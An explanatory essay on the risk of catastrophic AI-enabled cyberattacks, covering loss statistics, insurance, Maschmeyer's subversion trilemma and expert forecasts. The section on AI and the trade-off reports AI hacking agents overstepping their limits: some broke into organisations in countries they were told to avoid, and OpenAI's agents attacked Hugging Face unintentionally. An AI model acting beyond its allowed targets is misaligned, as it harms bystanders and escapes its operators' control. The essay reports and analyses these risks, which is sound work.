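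Secrecy gives organisations time to switch only until someone else makes the same discovery. The cryptographer Shafi Goldwasser argues in *In the age of AI and quantum computing, we need more cryptography, not less* (2026) that nobody can assume such discoveries will stay inside one country or a few laboratories.

A failed cipher can also let attackers forge digital signatures, which computers use to check that a software update really comes from its maker. Attackers could then cause a sudden disaster by sending the freezer controllers a harmful update that appeared genuine. The manufacturer could stop further forgeries by switching to a new signature method, but it would need a safe way to deliver the change. Switching would not restore the secrecy of old recordings that had already been decrypted.

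### Avoid, defend, remedy

Bernardi and colleagues offer a way to sort the measures a society can take. They divide the path to harm into five stages: someone develops an AI ability, it spreads to users, someone uses it dangerously, an initial harm follows, and the initial harm has wider effects. Rules for AI companies act on the first two stages. The researchers expect such rules to become less effective as training gets cheaper and more groups can build capable models, so they urge societies to work on the last three stages as well:

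- To *avoid* is to make the dangerous use harder or more costly for the attacker, for example through international agreements to prosecute cyberterrorists.
- To *defend* is to keep a dangerous use from causing the initial harm, for example by using AI to find and patch flaws.
- To *remedy* is to limit the wider effects once the initial harm has happened, for example with backup power for hospitals, compensation and drills for restarting the grid.

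The table applies these three types of measure to the harms described above.

| Harm | Avoid | Defend | Remedy |
|---|---|---|---|
| A large bank cannot pay | Prosecute attackers across borders | Separate the payment system from office computers | Central bank loans, rebuilding from clean copies |
| Corrupted bank records | Let few people change them | Compare them daily with other banks' records | Replay payments from a log that nobody can alter |
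| Hospital outage | Arrest ransomware gangs | Patch and separate medical systems | Backup power and paper procedures, but nothing for those who have died |
| Stolen model weights | Keep them on isolated machines | Block unusually large transfers | Warn defenders and speed up patching |
| Recorded messages | Send and keep fewer secrets | Switch to a safer cipher early | Change the plans that the messages reveal |

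For the first two harms, money spent on recovery can undo most of the damage. For stolen weights and recorded messages, remedies only limit how the thief can use what was taken, so a society has to rely much more on avoidance and defence. As a partial remedy for stolen documents, Bernardi and colleagues also suggest keeping false ones among the real ones so that a thief can't trust the collection.

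The framework helps people list their options but does not rank them, and the researchers make no claims about how well their examples would work. A hospital that can afford either a second generator or a new security team still has to estimate how often each would help. The generator would also help in a storm, which makes it easier to justify to people who doubt that an AI-enabled attack will happen.

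## What past losses and forecasts say about extreme events

There are records of how often ransomware strikes, but no cyberattack has yet ruined a society. Estimates of how likely such an attack is have to come from smaller losses, the reasons past attacks fell short, or expert judgement.

### The record since 1998

*Rewriting History* (Johansmeyer, 2026) collects cost estimates for the 24 cyber events since 1998 that hit many victims and cost at least $800 million in 2025 dollars. The two most expensive were the email worms SoBig in 2003 and MyDoom in 2004, at about $73 billion each. Together, the 24 events cost about $350 billion, according to *What Does Cyber Catastrophe Cost* (2026), while natural disasters cost $635.8 billion in 2024 alone. Johansmeyer concludes that no cyberattack has changed a society, and sees no sign in the data that more extreme ones would be devastating.

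None of the events reached $100 billion, the financial threshold Saeri and colleagues use for a catastrophe. But the five events of 2003 add up to about $132 billion, and few people remember that year as a catastrophe. A loss of that size does much less harm when it is spread over many countries and months.

Johansmeyer admits that the estimates are weak. Many come from popular lists of the worst computer viruses, and estimates for MyDoom range from $4 billion to $38.5 billion before adjusting for inflation. Fourteen of the 24 events happened by 2004, which Johansmeyer takes as a sign that security has matured. But many of the early figures come from one firm, mi2g, which critics accused of exaggerating the danger, so part of the decline may reflect who was making the estimates.

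### Heavy tails

One cyberattack can easily cost ten times as much as another. Losses are *heavy-tailed* when a few extreme events make up much of the total. Two of the 24 events, SoBig and MyDoom, account for about 40% of the total cost.

The usual formula for such losses is the Pareto distribution. If *m* is the smallest loss that the formula covers, the chance that an event costs more than *x* is

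P(loss > *x*) = (*m*/*x*)^*α*

The tail exponent *α* determines how quickly large events become rare. The smaller it is, the more common extreme losses are.

Suppose one event a year costs more than $1 billion. (The real rate is close to this, since 22 of Johansmeyer's events cost more than that in 28 years.) The share of these events that cost more than $100 billion is (1/100)^*α*.

| Tail exponent | Average wait for an event above $100 billion | Chance of at least one in 10 years | Chance of none in 28 years |
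|---|---|---|---|
| 1.5 | 1,000 years | 1% | 97% |
| 1 | 100 years | 10% | 76% |
| 0.7 | 25 years | 33% | 33% |

The last column shows that 28 years without such an event is only weak evidence that they are rare. Even if they happen every 25 years on average, there is a one-in-three chance of seeing none in that time. The record makes an exponent of 0.7 somewhat less plausible but doesn't rule it out.

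The exponent also determines whether the average of past losses is useful for predicting future ones. With an exponent of 0.7, events ten times as large are only a fifth as common, so losses between $10 billion and $100 billion add up to twice as much as those between $1 billion and $10 billion. Each higher tenfold range adds twice as much as the one before, without limit. A distribution with an exponent of 1 or less therefore has an infinite mean. Real losses can't be infinite, because the world has a limited amount to lose, but the average of past losses is still a poor guide when the exponent is this low, since a single new event can be larger than all the earlier ones combined.

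### Published estimates of the exponent

Most published estimates of the tail exponent for cyber losses are below 1. *Heavy-tailed distribution of cyber-risks* (Maillart and Sornette, 2008) found an exponent of 0.7, give or take 0.1, for the number of people whose identity data was lost in a breach, across different types and sizes of organisation. However, this exponent is for stolen records, and a breach of ten million records doesn't necessarily cost ten times as much as a breach of one million.

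*Infinite-mean models in risk management* (2024) cites two studies that found exponents between 0.6 and 0.7 for financial losses from cyber incidents. *Cyber Risk Frequency, Severity and Insurance Viability* (2021) also found exponents below 1 in most business sectors, using losses from 2008 to 2020, and questions whether cyber risk is insurable. But companies already insure other risks with exponents near 1. The 2024 paper lists exponents of about 0.9 for one insurer's marine losses and about 1 for some fire losses.

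These studies mostly cover losses at single organisations. The best evidence on events that hit many organisations at once comes from Henderson, Solomko and colleagues (2026), in *Simplifying Cyber Cat(astrophe)s with Cyber Kittens*. They used an AI model to sort insurance claims from 2020 to 2024 and found more than 150 events with at least two victims each. The exponent for the number of victims was 0.74. The largest event was the 2023 breach of MOVEit, a file-transfer program. The researchers estimate that an event 100 times as large would happen once every 206 years on average and cost about $200 billion.

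That figure is highly uncertain. When the researchers repeated the calculation on 10,000 resampled versions of their data, the waiting times had a standard deviation of 621 years. Averaging waiting times also makes the risk look smaller than averaging yearly risks would. If half the calculations gave 50 years and half gave 350, the average wait would be 200 years, but the average yearly risk would correspond to one event every 88 years. Applying the exponent of 0.74 directly to their four-year wait for a MOVEit-sized event gives about 127 years.

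The cost estimate is uncertain too, because it assumes losses grow in proportion to the number of victims. Losses could grow faster if there aren't enough repair teams, or more slowly, as when unaffected companies switched off their computers during NotPetya. The data also fit a lognormal distribution, in which extreme events become rare more quickly, and they end in 2024, before AI agents could carry out most of an attack.

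### Small samples and missing losses

With only 22 events above $1 billion, even perfect data would leave a wide margin of error. The standard error of the exponent is roughly the exponent divided by the square root of the number of events, so an estimate of 0.7 would be compatible with true values from about 0.4 to 1.0. In the example with one $1 billion event a year, a $100 billion event would then happen anywhere from once every six years to once every 100 years.

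Missing reports can also distort the exponent. Suppose 100 events cost more than $10 million and ten of those cost more than $100 million, so the true exponent is 1. If companies keep half of the 90 smaller events secret, researchers see 55 events, including the ten large ones. They then estimate an exponent of 0.74, which makes the tail look heavier than it is.

Something similar may have happened in Johansmeyer's data. Ten of the 22 events cost more than $10 billion, but an exponent of 0.7 implies only four or five. Journalists may have overlooked many attacks that cost $1 billion or $2 billion, or exaggerated the cost of the famous ones.

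Understating large losses has the opposite effect. Surnow notes in *Who Pays?* that companies probably underreport the business costs of ransomware attacks. Many events have no recorded cost. The standard commercial dataset, Advisen, has 165,545 entries for 2008 to 2021, but *Cyber Risk Taxonomies* (2024) had to drop every entry without a positive loss before analyzing the size of losses.

### What insurers cap and exclude

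The claims in insurance records have been checked, but the records understate the largest losses and may omit the smallest. Suppose a supermarket chain's policy pays up to $50 million and leaves the first $2 million of any loss to the chain. If a breach costs the chain $500 million, the insurer records a payment of $50 million. If it costs $1.5 million, the insurer may record nothing. Henderson and colleagues counted victims instead of dollars partly for this reason.

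Large companies buy several layers of cover, but these also have a limit. The hotel group Marriott had about $350 million of cover when it was hacked, and the bank Capital One had $400 million. The insurance industry can easily absorb a single loss of that size. Insurers worry more about thousands of customers claiming at once, and cyber insurers pass an unusually high share of their risk to reinsurers, which insure other insurers.

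Insurers also exclude some of the worst cases. After NotPetya, insurers of the drug company Merck refused to pay because their property policies excluded acts of war, but a New Jersey appeals court ruled against them in 2023. That year, Lloyd's began requiring insurers in its market to exclude state-backed attacks that significantly impair a country's ability to function. Cyber policies commonly exclude failures of the power grid or the internet.

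An insurer can therefore profit steadily from cyber policies even if a catastrophic attack is quite possible, because its policies exclude much of the damage such an attack would cause. But these exclusions are not evidence that an attack like this is likely. Insurers also exclude nuclear war, however small its chance, because the claims would all arrive together and could bankrupt them.

Henderson and colleagues are more optimistic. They point out that the insurance market survived five natural disasters in the past 20 years that each cost over $100 billion. That is a good argument that insurers could survive a $200 billion cyberattack. It is weaker evidence that the victims could, because they would have to bear any losses that exceeded their policies' limits or were excluded from coverage.

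### Why past attacks disappointed their planners

Governments have prepared cyberattacks for decades and usually achieved less than they hoped. Maschmeyer (2021), in *The Subversive Trilemma*, explains this by a conflict between three things that attackers want:

- *Speed* is how soon an attack takes effect after preparations begin.
- *Intensity* is how badly the attack harms each target and how many targets it reaches.
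- *Control* is how well the attacker can direct the target's systems and the effects of the attack.

Attackers who gain speed, reach or control tend to lose some of the other two, because they must work in secret on systems that someone else designed. If they hurry, they have less time to study the system, so they make more mistakes. If they enter more systems, more people have a chance to notice them. Careful control takes time and usually means choosing fewer targets. Stuxnet, a program that sabotaged Iranian nuclear centrifuges, took about five years to develop, yet it still spread far beyond its target, which led to its discovery.

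Maschmeyer tested the theory on five Russian operations against Ukraine.

| Operation | Preparation | Result |
|---|---|---|
| Election commission, 2014 | 2 to 3 months | Staff restored the computers from backups before the vote |
| Western power grid, 2015 | 19 months | Power returned within six hours |
| Kyiv power grid, 2016 | 31 months | Power returned within 75 minutes |
| NotPetya, 2017 | 6 months | Lasting data loss, far beyond Ukraine |
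| BadRabbit, 2017 | 12 months | Limited spread and little effect |

The attack that took the longest to prepare caused the shortest blackout. The hackers had not noticed that the equipment in Kyiv reversed network addresses, so their commands went to the wrong places. They were lucky in 2015, because all the power companies had discovered the intrusion months earlier and none had acted on it.

NotPetya was the only one of the five to shift the balance of power measurably, and Maschmeyer attributes its scale to a loss of control. The theory is therefore only partly reassuring. Maschmeyer asks whether an attack helped the attacker, but a society can suffer badly from an attack that helps nobody. An attacker who doesn't care about bystanders can give up control and keep speed and intensity.

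The evidence comes from one conflict, and the same hacking group carried out four of the five operations. Maschmeyer chose the case because conditions favoured the attackers, which makes their failures stronger evidence than usual. In *Cyber Operations and Maschmeyer's "Subversion Trilemma"*, Healey (2022) objects that the conclusion that cyber operations have limited use ignores several key factors. Maschmeyer (2022) replies in *The Subversive Trilemma in Cyber Conflict and Beyond* that cyber operations become less effective as the attacker's goals become more important and urgent.

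### Whether AI loosens the trade-off

Bahrami, Chang and colleagues (2026), in *The End of the Gray Zone?*, argue that the old limits came from the people doing the work. Analysts could study only so many targets, and programmers could write only so many exploits. If AI does this work, they expect attackers to gain speed, intensity and control together. (The two lead authors work at Dreadnode, which builds AI agents for hacking, and at the technology company Cisco.)

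The strongest evidence is that AI speeds up break-ins. CSIS's *Beyond Autonomous Attacks* reports that Anthropic's Mythos found and exploited zero-days in every major operating system and web browser by itself. The PaperCut attacker's agents needed less than four hours to get from a patch to a successful break-in. Preparing to attack a power grid takes different skills. In the 2015 grid attack, the hackers spent 14 of the operation's 19 months learning to operate the control systems. AI can read manuals quickly, but agents have little opportunity to practise on a real grid.

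AI has also made it easier to attack many targets at once, as in the PaperCut campaign, which used hundreds of agents. People's control over which targets the agents attack has improved much less. The PaperCut agents broke into organisations in countries that the attacker had told them to avoid, and OpenAI's agents attacked Hugging Face although OpenAI had not intended them to.

*The Impact of AI on the Cyber Offense-Defense Balance* describes how AI agents could help attackers control an intrusion. An agent inside a network can make its own decisions, so it needs fewer outside messages that might alert the defenders. But a hacked office computer may only be able to run a small model, while the defenders use a much better one. Attackers may also let AI make decisions because it is fast, even when it makes more mistakes.

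In *Artificial Intelligence and the Risk of Strategic Cyberattack*, Sulmeyer (2026) gives three reasons why cyberattacks have rarely had broad and lasting effects: attackers could not predict the results, secrecy rules hindered them, and they had too few experts. AI clearly eases the shortage of experts, but it does less to make results predictable and has no obvious effect on secrecy rules.

AI seems to increase the speed and scale of attacks more than it improves attackers' control over them. This is a drawback for a government that wants a precise weapon, and it puts everyone else at greater risk of large attacks that spread further than intended, as NotPetya did.

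Bahrami and colleagues add that attackers could make temporary damage last by attacking faster than victims recover. If agents wreck ten organisations a day and repair crews restore six, 120 organisations are out of action after 30 days, even though every outage is reversible. If AI helps the crews restore ten a day, the backlog stops growing. An article in Lawfare suggests that AI may strengthen small campaigns until they can take the place of war, even if the cyberwar people have predicted since the 1990s never happens.

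### Two errors about rare events

A past without a $100 billion loss is weak evidence of safety, especially when attackers' abilities have changed. Even if nothing changes, 28 years without such a loss only put the yearly chance below about 11%, by the rule of thumb for events that have never happened. Suppose the chance was 1% a year until AI raised it to 10% in 2026. The increase could not be detected from loss records before 2026. Seven more years without such a loss would not rule it out either, because there is a 48% chance of that even at 10% a year.

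The opposite mistake is to treat a possible event as a probable one. GovAI's scenario shows how 100 million Americans could lose power for a week, but it doesn't show whether to expect this once in ten years or once in 10,000. A detailed scenario can also seem more likely than it is, because each added step makes it more vivid but less probable. If a scenario needs six independent steps and each has a 50% chance, the whole sequence has a 1.6% chance.

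### What experts and investors expect

Forecasters can take recent changes into account, but their answers are hard to compare because they rarely mean the same event.

| Source | Who judged | Event | Answer |
|---|---|---|---|
| Saeri and colleagues | Experts from a panel of 272 | Over one million deaths, over $100 billion in losses or comparable harm, from AI-enabled weapons or cyberattacks | 21% by 2030, or 12% with practical precautions |
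| Axios, *The Big One* | Seven former officials and security experts | A major AI-enabled cyberattack, without a threshold | No probability |
| VandeHei and Allen | More than 50 leaders | Constant and highly disruptive attacks, without a threshold | Unanimous agreement for the next 18 months |
| Attar and Habib | Bridgewater, an investment firm | An "economically destabilizing" attack, without a figure | One in three within a year |

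The survey by Saeri and colleagues has the clearest threshold, but its 21% estimate is for a category that includes biological, chemical, nuclear and autonomous weapons as well as cyberattacks. The experts rated only risks in their own fields, and they answered in late 2025, before most of the AI advances and attacks of 2026.

The experts' estimates may also be too high. Even assuming practical precautions, they gave each of the 24 risks in the survey at least a 5% chance of causing a catastrophe by 2030. If the risks were independent, the chance of at least one catastrophe within five years would be at least 71%. Saeri and colleagues warn against combining the estimates this way because the risks are probably linked, and they describe the numbers as a summary of beliefs. Forecasting tournaments have put the chance of a far worse event, with 800 million deaths, between 0.01% and 0.35% by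 2030.

Axios asked seven experts what a major AI-enabled attack would look like and what worried them most, questions that invite frightening answers. Michael Hayden, a former director of the CIA, was the most definite, calling an attack on an unprecedented scale "assured", perhaps in one year, perhaps in five. Paul Nakasone, who led the National Security Agency, said a state that had broken into food or water systems could accidentally cause an outage if it lost control of an AI agent. The experts tended to think accidental escalation was at least as likely as a deliberate attack. Some said a series of smaller attacks could be just as dangerous as a big one.

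*Behind the Curtain — AI 2027* (VandeHei and Allen, 2026), also for Axios, describes the larger group of leaders, which included both supporters and critics of rapid AI development. They expected outages to become something people have to live with in 2027. In their best case, people occasionally lose access to their bank or to air travel for a day, which would be a serious nuisance but far below most thresholds for a catastrophe. VandeHei and Allen say they are not making a forecast, and most of the leaders spoke privately, so nobody can check later who was right.

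The one-in-three estimate comes from Attar and Habib (2026), in *Current Efforts Aren't Enough to Slow the AI Cyber Virus*, a report for Bridgewater, the world's largest hedge fund. They point out that the number of zero-days in known attacks has roughly doubled since capable hacking models became freely available, and that the average time between a flaw's disclosure and its exploitation has fallen from a month to 11 days. They also think attackers are only beginning to learn how to use AI. These are good reasons to expect more attacks, but they don't show how many will damage a whole economy. Bridgewater says it is "managing money" on the basis of the estimate, so it has a reason to get the number right, though a cautious investor may also prepare for more trouble than it expects.

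How alarming Bridgewater's one-in-three estimate is depends on what "economically destabilizing" means. In the example with an exponent of 0.7, an attack costing more than $10 billion has an 18% chance in a given year. One in three is less than twice that, and such an increase is easy to believe given how much attackers have gained from AI. For an attack costing more than $100 billion, the example gives 4% a year, so Bridgewater's estimate would mean that the risk had grown more than eightfold. AI could have raised the risk that much, but there is no sign of that yet in the attacks of 2026, since none with a known cost came close to $100 billion.

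Entrepreneur's *AI Leaders Are Privately Gaming Out What Happens* cites an October 2026 Axios report that many AI industry insiders expect a catastrophic event within six to 12 months, most likely a cyberattack on banking, the internet, power or water. Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, warned that a swarm of AI agents could take over the internet and cause "hundreds of billions of dollars in damage". Greg Notch, the chief technology officer of the security company Expel, called that idea "far-fetched". Amodei gave no probability, so they may disagree more about how likely this is than about what AI can do.
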